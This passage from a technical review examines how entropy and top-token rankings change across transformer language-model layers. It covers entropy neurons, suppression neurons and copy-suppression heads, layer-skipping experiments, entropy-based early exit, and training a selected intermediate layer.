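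In three of the four models, the layer where the options took over the top ranks was a good predictor of the layer where patching began to change the type of answer. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where tokens such as "neutral" stayed near the top although they weren't among the options.

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the final top token reached rank 1. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a lens that ranks "the" first by default will be right early whenever "the" is the final top token. But the difference remained when they instead recorded the layer from which the token stayed at rank 1, which excludes early matches that don't last.

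A token's position in the answer also affected when it became the top prediction. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. An entropy profile averaged over the whole answer would blend these three different cases.

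### When predictions settle

Hu measured settling depth in six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In five of them, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was highest in gpt-oss-20B, at 85%, and lowest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 33%. The median token in gpt-oss-20B settled 87% of the way through the model.

In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, entropy fell in the middle of the model, before the top token settled. The distribution therefore narrowed while a different token often still ranked first. The final top token may have been among the candidates all along, or it may have entered after the narrowing. Hu saved the 256 most probable tokens at every layer, which would be enough to distinguish these two possibilities in most cases, but reports only when the top token settled.

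In the same two models, the divergence from the final distribution fell gradually with depth, while entropy rose before it fell. So while entropy was rising, the average prediction became more spread out but also closer to a concentrated final distribution. A layer with a positive ΔH may therefore be replacing poor candidates with better ones, not just adding more.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the whole next-token distribution to define settling. A token settles at the first layer where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that layer's distribution and the final one is 0.5 or less. They apparently measure the divergence in bits, since they also try a threshold of 0.75, which is above the maximum in nats. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, function words and stock phrases settled early, while answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled late.

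This definition can count a token as unsettled long after its rank has stopped changing. Suppose the final output gives one token nearly all the probability. A layer that already ranks this token first, with a probability of 0.1, and spreads the rest over thousands of others has a divergence of about 0.76 bits. The divergence doesn't fall to 0.5 until the token's probability reaches about 0.3. A late settling depth may therefore mean only that the top token's probability rose late. The definition can also count a token as settled too soon, because it uses the first layer below the threshold even if the divergence rises again in later layers.

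Chen and colleagues call the tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers "deep-thinking tokens" and found that answers with a larger share of them were more often correct. Over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687, compared with 0.571 for low entropy at the final layer. They computed each correlation from only five groups of answers, so the individual values are noisy. The comparison also leaves out entropy at earlier layers, so it doesn't show that settling depth predicts accuracy better than a full entropy profile.

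Some transformers settle on their top prediction earlier. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied both lenses to protein language models, which predict the amino acids in a protein sequence. The top prediction was often final well before the last layer, and the later layers mainly adjusted the model's confidence in it. Falling entropy in those layers would mostly reflect probability moving towards a token that already ranked first.

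The remaining candidates can keep changing after the top token settles. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) ran the largest GPT-2 on news articles and recorded the layer at which the token in each of the top five ranks stopped changing. The ranks tended to settle in order. In one example, "toy" settled into first place at layer 44, "ball" into second at layer 45 and "ribbon" into third at layer 46. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, determining the top-ranked token, then the second-ranked, and so on.

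But they found the same order, though less consistently, in a GPT-2 with random weights, and they take this as a sign that the order is built into the architecture. A simpler statistical explanation may be enough. When many values are drawn from a Gaussian, the gap between the largest and second largest is on average roughly twice the gap between the second and third, and three times the gap between the third and fourth. If the later layers disturb all the logits by similar amounts, the top token is the hardest to dislodge and the lower ranks swap for longer. The ranks would then settle in order even if no layer were selecting between candidates.

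## Which model components widen or narrow the distribution

A layer's entropy change combines the effects of its attention heads and of thousands of feed-forward neurons. Each neuron is one unit in the feed-forward block's hidden layer, and it adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers have worked out what some of these components do, mostly in GPT-2 and other models released between 2019 and 2024. Effect sizes may well differ in newer models. Many of the components can either raise or lower entropy.

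The reason lies in how entropy responds to a single logit. Raising the logit of token v by a small amount δ changes entropy by about

δ × p(v) × (−ln p(v) − H).

The bracket is the token's surprisal minus the current entropy. It is positive when p(v) is below exp(−H), the reciprocal of the effective number of tokens. Raising a token's logit therefore increases entropy if the token's probability is below this threshold and decreases it if the probability is above. In the toy distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which has 2.56 effective tokens, the threshold is 0.39. Raising the leading token's logit by 1 lowers entropy from 0.94 to 0.55 nats, while raising one of the other logits by 1 increases it to 1.07.

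### Feed-forward updates that promote tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) gave an early account of how feed-forward blocks change the distribution. They split each block's output into its neurons' contributions and multiplied each contribution by the unembedding to get the amount it adds to every token's logit. The tokens a neuron promoted most strongly often had something in common, such as being drinks or pronouns.

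Geva and colleagues then examined 2,000 Wikipedia examples in a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. At each layer, they measured how much the ten largest feed-forward contributions added to the logit of a token that had just reached first place for good or had just lost it. In GPT-2, tokens that reached first place received 1.3 on average, with a typical maximum of 8.5 and minimum of −4.9. Tokens that lost it received 0.1 on average, with a maximum of 4.0 and a minimum of −3.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks work mainly by promoting tokens, so a token loses first place because another overtakes it rather than because its own logit is pushed down.

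Softmax blurs the distinction between promoting and eliminating tokens, because only differences between logits matter. A token that receives 0 loses probability if the other tokens receive 2, and adding 10 to every token's score would turn all eliminations into promotions without changing the distribution. An intervention by Geva and colleagues gives better evidence that the neurons promote the tokens they appear to promote. Switching on ten GPT-2 neurons associated with words such as "safe" and "thank" reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5% to 30.8%, although perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

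They didn't measure entropy, and promoting a token can either raise or lower it. If a block adds 4 to the logit of one of the 0.1 tokens in the toy distribution, that token's probability rises to 86% and entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.50 nats. Judged by ΔH, this would count as pruning, even though the block has put a new token in first place.

The pattern changed in the last layers of both models, where some large contributions strongly pushed down the leading token. Many came from a small group of neurons that promote rare tokens and were active mainly when the input was very short or the next token was obvious. Geva and colleagues suggest that these neurons pass the distribution on without changing its top tokens. Promoting rare tokens would tend to raise entropy, so these layers could appear to widen the set of candidates after the top prediction was effectively settled.

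### Neurons that predict, suppress or partition

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) sorted neurons by how their effects are distributed across the vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and has little effect on most others. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a similar set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest, for example by favouring tokens that begin with a space.

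These types differ in how their effects are distributed across tokens. Prediction and suppression neurons both have effects with high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens receive extreme values, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have effects with high variance because they affect most of the vocabulary. In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random weights, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onward, and suppression neurons became much more common in the final layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so it isn't limited to models that use the same embedding table for input and output.

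Suppression neurons can raise or lower entropy. Gurnee and colleagues found that they activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, tends to fire when a year is plausible, and perhaps already likely. Lowering the logits of years raises entropy if the leading candidate is a year, and reduces it if the years are all weak candidates. "Pruning" describes only the second case well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine into a better-calibrated estimate, which could require raising or lowering entropy.

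Partition neurons can come closest to literally pruning tokens from the distribution. Suppose half the probability lies on tokens that begin with a space and half on the rest, with the same entropy within each group. Ruling out one group lowers entropy by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But a partition neuron that suppresses the likelier group can raise entropy by bringing the two groups' probabilities closer together.

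All these labels come from multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding, so they leave out the neuron's effects through later layers. This matters least in the final layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up to Gurnee and colleagues' work, tested importance more directly by setting the outputs of universal neurons (those that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models) to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially for neurons in early layers, while removing the non-universal neurons changed them very little. This is surprising because non-universal neurons made up more than 95% of the total in Gurnee and colleagues' models. The follow-up measured the change by KL divergence, which can't be used to tell whether the predictions became wider or narrower.

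### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with very large weights but the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. This was odd because weight decay penalizes large weights, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. When they fixed the neuron's activation at high values, entropy rose strongly while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron one layer below, whose output vector pointed in nearly the opposite direction, lowered entropy. They called the first an entropy neuron and the second an anti-entropy neuron, but cautioned that raising the first one's activation sometimes lowered entropy.

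*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) clarified how entropy neurons widen the distribution. GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, but its unembedding maps about a dozen directions to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions, which makes the residual vector longer with little direct effect on the logits. The final normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the differences between logits.

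Entropy rises but the tokens stay in the same order, as happens when outlier dimensions grow. "Expansion" is a misleading name for this because the neuron doesn't promote any particular token.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss (the surprisal of the correct token). They then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made little difference to the effect of random neurons, but it removed about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, most of the effect must therefore come through something other than the divisor, so there is less reason to expect the ranking of tokens to stay fixed.

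Entropy neurons appear to protect against confident mistakes. When a 100-token passage is followed by an exact repeat, GPT-2 Small predicts the repeat with low entropy. Holding one entropy neuron at its average level from the first 100 tokens reduced that entropy by up to 70%, though the absolute drop was small. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was at most 20%. Holding down some others raised entropy slightly, so entropy neurons don't all affect entropy in the same direction.

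Training may affect how common the mechanism is. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, one trained without dropout and one with it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The unembedding of the version trained with dropout came closer to mapping some directions to zero.

Blocks in intermediate layers can raise logit-lens entropy in the same way, even if they only store information for a later layer. A tuned lens can learn to remove this information before normalisation. An unnormalised readout, like the one Tan and colleagues used for single blocks in Qwen and Llama, does not capture the effect at all.

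### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is uncertain about the next token, it can fall back on base rates, meaning how common each token is overall. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move predictions towards or away from these rates. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training text was public, so they could count the tokens. On average, the model's predictions were closer to the base rates when their entropy was higher.

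Another experiment also replaced neurons' activations with their averages, but prevented the logits from changing along one direction, in which each token's logit moves in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If a neuron works by shifting predictions along that direction, most of its effect should disappear. For some last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% of the effect disappeared.

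These neurons add different amounts to different tokens, so they can change the ranking, and their effect on entropy depends on the text. One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence on ordinary text and brings the output closer to the base rates. It suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which would bring the output closer to the base rates only if the model otherwise overpredicts common tokens, as Stolfo and colleagues conclude. But on repeated passages, holding this neuron's activation down increased entropy, so the neuron had been narrowing the distribution there. A plausible reason is that the copied token already has most of the probability, and suppressing other common tokens gives it even more.

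### Attention heads that suppress copied tokens

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", some of GPT-2 Small's earlier layers predict "love" again. Attention head L10H7, in the second-to-last layer, attends to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that this kind of suppression is the head's main function on all kinds of text.

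Their analysis of the weights found that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When they replaced everything the head does except copy suppression with averages, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence from the model's normal output. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models.

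McDougall and colleagues measured entropy directly by subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the distribution. Most heads lowered entropy. L10H7 stood out for raising it, and two other heads that suppress likely tokens also raised it. The appendix is inconsistent about calibration. Its plot shows L10H7 reducing overconfidence, so removing the head should make the model more overconfident, but according to the text, removal makes the model underconfident.

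Copy suppression can raise entropy without adding new candidates. "War" may already have been a candidate, but with too little probability. Stronger suppression could make "war" overtake "love" and dominate the distribution, which would lower entropy.

### Late correction of confidence

Some models seem to become overconfident a few layers before the output, then less so by the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions at every layer. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. In Phi-2, accuracy stopped improving at about layer 26, but the gap kept growing until about layer 28 and then shrank up to the last layer, 31. Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed similar trends.

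Joshi and colleagues report calibration error, not entropy. But if a layer was overconfident and accuracy stays level, a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy means lower average confidence, which usually goes with higher entropy. For example, if the probability of answer B falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the other three options share the rest equally, entropy rises from 0.43 to 1.11 nats and the effective number of tokens roughly doubles, though B is still the most likely answer. The distribution would then widen in the same layers where many published profiles of generated text show entropy falling. Both results can be true, because a multiple-choice letter is an unusual kind of next token, and Joshi and colleagues found the correction harder to isolate on reasoning tasks.

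They also asked whether entropy neurons were responsible. They rebuilt the unembedding without the 5%, 10% or 15% of directions that it reads most weakly, saw only small changes in calibration error, and concluded that those directions play a supporting role. This test can't rule out entropy neurons because it changes the unembedding but not the residual stream. The part of the vector that the unembedding ignores still adds to the vector's length, so normalisation still shrinks the logits. Freezing the normalisation's divisor, as Stolfo and colleagues did, would be the right test.

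Joshi and colleagues' other experiment suggests that something else also contributes. They averaged the directions in which the residual stream moved over Phi-2's last three layers, then added a small amount of that average back in. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on question sets they hadn't used to find the direction, but the method didn't work in Mistral or Llama 2. The direction wasn't confined to the part of the space that the unembedding ignores. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applies the same layer-by-layer approach to fake-news detection, where an attacker rewrites articles in a different style.

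### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | Sign of ΔH | Do token ranks change? | Does "expansion" or "pruning" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-promoting updates and prediction neurons | Positive while a weak token gains ground, negative once it dominates | Often | Expansion at first; later often replacement |
| Suppression neurons | Positive for likely tokens, negative for unlikely ones | Often | Pruning, if the tokens were weak candidates |
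| Partition neurons | Usually negative if they favour the likelier group | Yes | Pruning, in that case |
| Entropy neurons | Mostly positive | Hardly, if they act through normalisation | Neither |
| Token-frequency neurons | Either, depending on the text | Yes | Neither |
| Copy-suppressing heads | Usually positive | Sometimes | Neither, unless new candidates enter |
| Late correction of confidence | Probably positive | Apparently little at the top | Neither |

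Even the full distribution may not be enough to identify the mechanism that changed it. Suppose the distribution is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and an entropy neuron divides all the logits by 1.2. The distribution becomes (0.63, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12), with a ΔH of about +0.13. A copy-suppressing head that lowers the leading token's logit by 0.32 produces the same distribution. An update that raises a weaker token's logit by 1 also gives a ΔH of about +0.13, but it promotes a particular token, and the distribution becomes (0.60, 0.23, 0.09, 0.09).

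To separate these cases, a researcher could decode the layer's output twice, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its value before the layer. The rise from the entropy neuron would disappear in the frozen version, while the other two would remain. The researcher can then use the formula at the start of this section to divide the remaining change among heads and neurons, multiplying each one's effect on every token's logit by p(v) × (−ln p(v) − H) and adding up the results. These contributions sum to the total change only when the changes are small, so the largest ones need checking by removing the component and recalculating the entropy. The common shortcut of multiplying a component's output by the unembedding and ignoring normalisation would miss almost all of an entropy neuron's effect.

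Further checks can identify the type of component. A head that mostly lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to is likely performing copy suppression. A neuron is probably a token-frequency neuron if its effect mostly vanishes when the logits can't move along the token-frequency direction.

The effect of removing a component is harder to interpret at the model's final output, because later components may compensate. McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small and found that the copy-suppressing heads then had less to suppress. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads, and other heads took over some of the copying. Decoding right after the altered layer avoids the problem because no later layer has run, but it shows only how the component affects that layer's ΔH, not whether the change affected the output.

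## Experiments that skip layers, stop early or train intermediate layers

An entropy profile describes the readout after each layer, but testing whether a layer is necessary requires an intervention. Ali and colleagues skipped layers while six models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each prompt included one worked example, and the model's answer was whichever letter from A to D had the highest probability. For each question, they ranked the layers by ΔH and skipped those with the largest rises in entropy or, in separate runs, those with the largest falls. They skipped a layer by setting its contribution to the residual stream to zero. They skipped 10% to 50% of the layers, in steps of 10 percentage points, and compared the results with skipping layers at random.

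In the two Llama 3.2 models (1B and 3B), skipping just the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance (25%). In three of the four Gemma 2 models, skipping large rises did more damage than skipping large falls. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B showed the reverse, and Ali and colleagues leave open whether instruction tuning is the reason. They conclude that expansion is usually more critical than pruning.

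At the higher percentages, the two groups of layers no longer match these labels. For example, if entropy rises at only four of a model's 16 layers, skipping the 50% with the "largest rises" removes those four and four others where entropy fell or stayed level. The single-layer result in the Llama models avoids this problem, but it doesn't quite fit the stated percentages, since 10% of Llama 3.2 3B's 28 layers is nearly three layers.

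### Early layers matter whatever their entropy change

Ali and colleagues don't say in the text which layers they skipped. With a blank prompt, the Llama entropy profiles start low, rise to a long plateau and fall in the late layers. If the profiles on MMLU questions are similar, entropy rises most in the first few layers and falls most in the last few.

Removing an early layer often severely damages a model's accuracy. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, scored every attention and feed-forward block by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a block's contribution to accuracy over different combinations of the other blocks. Averaging over every combination would take too long, so they removed at most four adjacent blocks at a time. In Llama 3 8B, both blocks of the first layer and the feed-forward block of the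 second scored highest. They called such blocks cornerstone layers, and then tested models on six question-answering tasks with one block removed at a time.

| Model | Average drop in performance without one cornerstone block | Average drop without one other block |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.5% | 1.3% |

In the Llama models, removing a cornerstone block typically reduced accuracy to random guessing, as in the skipping experiment. Skipping the second layer on every question, without calculating entropy, might therefore cause the same drop.

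Skipping layers at random doesn't control for this. A 16-layer model might score 50% with all its layers, 25% if either one of the first two is skipped, and 48% if any other layer is skipped. Skipping one layer at random would lower the score by about 5 points on average, while always skipping the second layer would lower it by 25. Skipping the second layer would look exceptionally damaging compared with the random baseline, even if that layer's ΔH had nothing to do with the damage.

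Belrose and colleagues also deleted layers one at a time in other models and found that only the first mattered much. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 and Pythia models were robust to deleting a single middle layer or swapping neighbouring ones, but that changing the first layer was catastrophic. They suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, so without it the later layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on.

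They also found that the entropy of the output became very high when they deleted the first layer. If an early layer widened the set of candidates, one would expect removing it to leave the later layers with a narrower set. This isn't a direct test of the Llama result, because readout entropy starts high in GPT-2 and low in the small Llama models. But it would be easy to record the entropy of the final output for every skipped layer in the MMLU experiment.

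Late layers, where the largest falls in entropy probably occur, tend to matter less. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little influence on what the later layers computed. Skipping such a layer only at earlier positions in the text also affected predictions at later positions much less than skipping a first-half layer did. The claim that "expansion is more critical than pruning" could therefore just mean that early layers are more critical than late ones. Layer depth might also explain the exception, if the largest falls in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B are in early layers.

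The last layer is a partial exception. In *ShortGPT* (2024), removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its feed-forward block caused most of that increase, raising perplexity to 12.35, while removing only its attention block raised it to 7.65. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) compared each layer's output with the previous layer's and found that the last layer changed the residual stream's direction more than any other layer did in Llama 2 7B and 13B.

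Damage of this kind may not show up in MMLU scores. If a layer only scales up the logits, skipping it could raise perplexity a lot without changing the order of A, B, C and D, and therefore without lowering accuracy. Scoring by the top letter thus underestimates the importance of layers that mainly adjust confidence, which are probably common among the layers where entropy falls most.

### What a multiple-choice score misses

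MMLU accuracy can also collapse because of the test's multiple-choice format. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) cut Llama 3.1 8B down to a minimal set of layers for MMLU. Removing either of two layers from this set then caused a large drop on MMLU but had little effect on knowledge tasks. A score of 25% may therefore mean that the model still has the relevant knowledge but can no longer connect its answer to a letter.

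Other tasks can be more sensitive to layer changes than multiple-choice tests. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that models scored zero on grade-school mathematics and programming problems after layers were deleted or inserted, which is why the study switched to multiple-choice benchmarks. Many layers that seem dispensable on MMLU might be essential for writing out solutions.

When enough layers are missing, it is hard to tell from a multiple-choice score which ones were removed. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) compares methods that pick layers to delete and then fit a correction to the remaining model. Removing 7 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers with two such methods reduced average accuracy on five tests from 60.0% to about 46%, and removing 10 reduced it to about 40–41%. Ali and colleagues skipped up to half the layers with no correction. In that range, all their conditions may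 score so close to chance that small differences between them mean little.

### Damage at the first token

Skipping a layer for the whole prompt affects every position, but ΔH for an answer describes only the position where the model gives that answer. The layer may have been essential at another position.

Massive activations are one likely reason. These are a few entries of the residual stream, usually at the first token of a text, that grow to hundreds or thousands of times the normal size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced them to a single layer in each model studied (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). After they formed, the first token's vector hardly changed across later layers or between prompts. From the next layer on, attention heads gave that token a disproportionate share of their weight, a pattern known as an attention sink.

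Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks create massive activations and that a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer creates them. In an experiment reported in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), removing only what this layer's feed-forward block adds at the beginning-of-text token made the attention sinks disappear.

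Skipping such a layer changes how attention works at every later layer. This may make the answer worse, whatever the layer did to the candidates at the answer's own position. The size of the effect probably depends on the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting massive activations to zero made perplexity significantly worse in some models, including LLaMA 2 7B, but had little or no effect in others, including Falcon 2 11B. Sun and colleagues report that massive activations can be suppressed without making a model worse at predicting text, but they did so by changing the architecture, so a model trained with massive activations may still rely on them.

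### A control for depth and update size

A fair test has to compare layers at the same depth that change the residual stream by similar amounts. The size of a layer's update can be measured relative to the vector it receives:

relative update size = ‖h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1)‖ / ‖h_(ℓ−1)‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The angle between h_(ℓ−1) and h_ℓ should be matched as well, because a long update that only stretches the vector disappears in the final normalisation.

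A model has only one layer at each depth, so the best match for a layer is the same layer on another question. A researcher could skip layer 5 on every question, then compare questions where it had a large positive ΔH with questions where its ΔH was close to zero. The two groups should have similar update sizes, and the intact model should have been about equally confident in its answers to both, because skipping a layer more easily changes answers the model only narrowly preferred. If accuracy fell by 10 points in the first group and by 3 in the second, ΔH would help predict the layer's importance beyond what depth and update size predict, whereas a drop of 6 points in both groups would mean that it adds nothing to them.

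A control that takes less compute is to shuffle the choices of which layer to skip between questions. If the largest rise in entropy is at layer 2 on 90% of questions and at layer 3 on the rest, the researcher skips layer 2 on a random 90% of questions and layer 3 on the others. Each layer is skipped exactly as often as before, but the choice no longer depends on the question's entropy profile. If the shuffled version does just as much damage, the result can be explained by which layers are skipped and how often, without using each question's entropy profile.

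Skipping the layer only at the answer position would address the first-token problem. Massive activations would stay in place and the model would process the question normally, so any remaining damage would come from the position where ΔH was measured. Another option is to replace the layer's output at each position with its average over many prompts. This would largely preserve massive activations, because they barely differ between prompts, but would remove whatever the layer computes for a particular question.

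### Low entropy as a signal to stop

Early exit saves computation by ending the pass through the layers once an intermediate prediction seems certain enough. DeeBERT (2020) and CALM (2022) are early examples, and *Think Just Enough* (2025) notes that such methods need changes to the architecture or additional classifiers. (Its own method uses entropy to end a written chain of reasoning, so it saves tokens, not layers.)

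Later methods can use the model's own unembedding. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), the readout keeps only the tokens that are possible labels, and the model stops at the first layer where the top label's probability exceeds a threshold. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy with a threshold every few layers. Once the entropy falls below the threshold, the remaining layers process only a start token and the candidate answer token, which takes much less compute than processing the full prompt. Low entropy here signals that the rest of the prompt is no longer needed.

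The rule in *RKSC* (2026) stops the model at a layer if the layer is past a minimum depth and its entropy is below a threshold and has changed by less than a set amount since the previous layer. The minimum depth is a sensible precaution, because a readout in the first layers can have very low entropy just from ranking the input token first. The limit on the change in entropy doesn't ensure that the prediction has settled, because entropy can stay the same when a different token becomes the top prediction. The model could therefore stop right after its prediction changed. The printed algorithm also leaves out the final normalisation, so the length of the hidden-state vector can affect when the model stops.

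A strict entropy threshold guarantees a clear favourite. Meng and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.25 nats, and any distribution with entropy at or below that level gives its top token a probability of at least about 93%. But a distribution with a clear favourite can still have high entropy if the rest of its probability is spread thinly over many tokens. An entropy rule would then continue to later layers where a rule based on the top probability might stop. Neither rule shows whether the favourite would stay the same in later layers.

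The accuracy lost at a given threshold gives some indication of whether low-entropy predictions were settled. A large loss would show that many were not, since the full model would have corrected them. A small loss is harder to interpret. If the full model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the early-exit version answers 690, the two may differ on only 10 questions, or early exit may have lost 60 correct answers and gained 50 others. To find out whether predictions were settled, a researcher has to count how often the top token at the exit matches the one at the last layer.

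Tuning can also keep the loss of accuracy small. *SimLens* sets how often to check entropy by choosing the fastest option that keeps this loss within a set limit. This is good engineering, but because the option was chosen to meet the limit, meeting it on the questions used for tuning is no evidence about what low entropy means. Fixing the threshold in advance and comparing low-entropy predictions with all predictions at the same layer would be more informative. If 95% of the low-entropy predictions at layer 20 match the final output and 93% of all predictions there do too, most predictions are settled by that depth and entropy adds little. If the first figure is still 95% but only 60% of all predictions match, low entropy is a good sign of a settled answer.

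### Training a layer chosen from the profile

Tan and colleagues used entropy to decide which layer to train. Their method, Bottom-up Policy Optimization, modifies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely. GRPO normally adjusts the distribution at the model's output. Bottom-up Policy Optimization first adjusts the distribution read from an intermediate layer, then switches to ordinary GRPO. During the first phase, the full model still generates the answers, but the updates change only the unembedding and the layers up to the chosen one. This phase lasted 30 steps for Qwen3-4B and 20 for the other models.

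They chose the last layer at which the feed-forward block had a positive entropy change, and called it the boundary layer. This entropy change is the block-level measure, computed without final normalisation, so the lengths of the vectors may affect the choice of layer. In both Qwen3 models, the boundary was layer 6 of 36. In the two OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with extra pretraining, it was close to the output, so the name "bottom-up" doesn't fit their training very well. These models have 28 and 32 layers, and the paper gives the boundaries as layers 27 and 31 in its description of the training but 26 and 30 in its comparison of layers.

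The results below are average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with layer numbers in brackets.

| Model | GRPO alone | Boundary layer first | Other layers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.08 | 58.51 (6) | 57.98 (26), 58.34 (35) |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.23 | 66.36 (6) | 53.56 (21), 60.66 (35) |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.58 | 19.59 (26) | 6.89 (16), 4.43 (6) |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.11 | 27.79 (30) | 4.03 (16), 4.27 (6) |

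The boundary layer did best in all four models and was the only choice that beat GRPO in three of them. The gains extended to other subjects, where the Qwen3 models averaged 1.83 points above GRPO, and to programming, where they averaged 0.62 points above it. Measuring the entropies for Qwen3-4B took about three and a half minutes, while training took over 13 hours.

In Qwen3-4B, though, the choice of layer barely mattered, with all three options scoring within 0.53 points of each other. Tan and colleagues also trained this model with GRPO at a tenth of the usual learning rate above layer 6, without any intermediate distribution. It scored 58.12, a gain of 3.04 points, compared with 3.43 for the full method. Most of the improvement in this model could therefore come from changing the upper layers more slowly. Training the upper layers more slowly didn't help OctoThinker-3B, which scored 17.95,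 below GRPO alone.

Repeating the runs with three random seeds gave average gains of 3.77, 2.53, 1.95 and 3.62 points, in the order of the table. The 1.95-point gain for OctoThinker-3B is doubtful because it includes a score of 3.86 on the 2025 AIME, one of the four problem sets, while the main results give 0.42 for the same model and test. With 0.42, the average gain would be about 1.1 points.

The comparison of layers is better evidence for the entropy rule. Random guessing would pick the best of three layers in all four models about once in 81 attempts. But Tan and colleagues introduce the rule in that comparison as a pattern that the best-performing layers share, so they may have chosen it partly because of these results. They also didn't train the layers next to the boundary. Training layer 5 or 7 in Qwen3-8B would show whether the exact boundary matters or any early layer would do.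 For the OctoThinker models, simply training a layer near the output works as well as following the entropy rule, but this fails for Qwen3-8B.

The boundary in the Qwen3 models may also have a different meaning. Sun and colleagues traced massive activations in Qwen3-8B to the feed-forward block of the seventh layer, and Shi and colleagues identified layer 7 as their source in Qwen3-4B. The supposed end of "exploration" at layer 6 is therefore next to the point where attention starts to concentrate on the first token. This may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking in other models before treating the boundary as the end of a stage of reasoning.

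Training layer 6 of Qwen3-4B for 50 steps instead of 30 left the model with an average score of 42.11, below the 47.44 it had before any training. After 70 steps, the score was 9.89. The distribution at layer 6 stayed close to those at later layers at first, but drifted away with prolonged training, and the model's perplexity got worse.

A likely reason is that layer 6 normally produces vectors for the 30 layers above it to use. Training it to rank the right token first in its own readout changes those vectors, and the upper layers can't adapt until the second phase. Evidently a layer can get better at predicting tokens through the unembedding while the whole model gets worse, so the distribution read from layer 6 isn't simply an early version of the model's answer.

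## What classifiers can predict from entropy profiles

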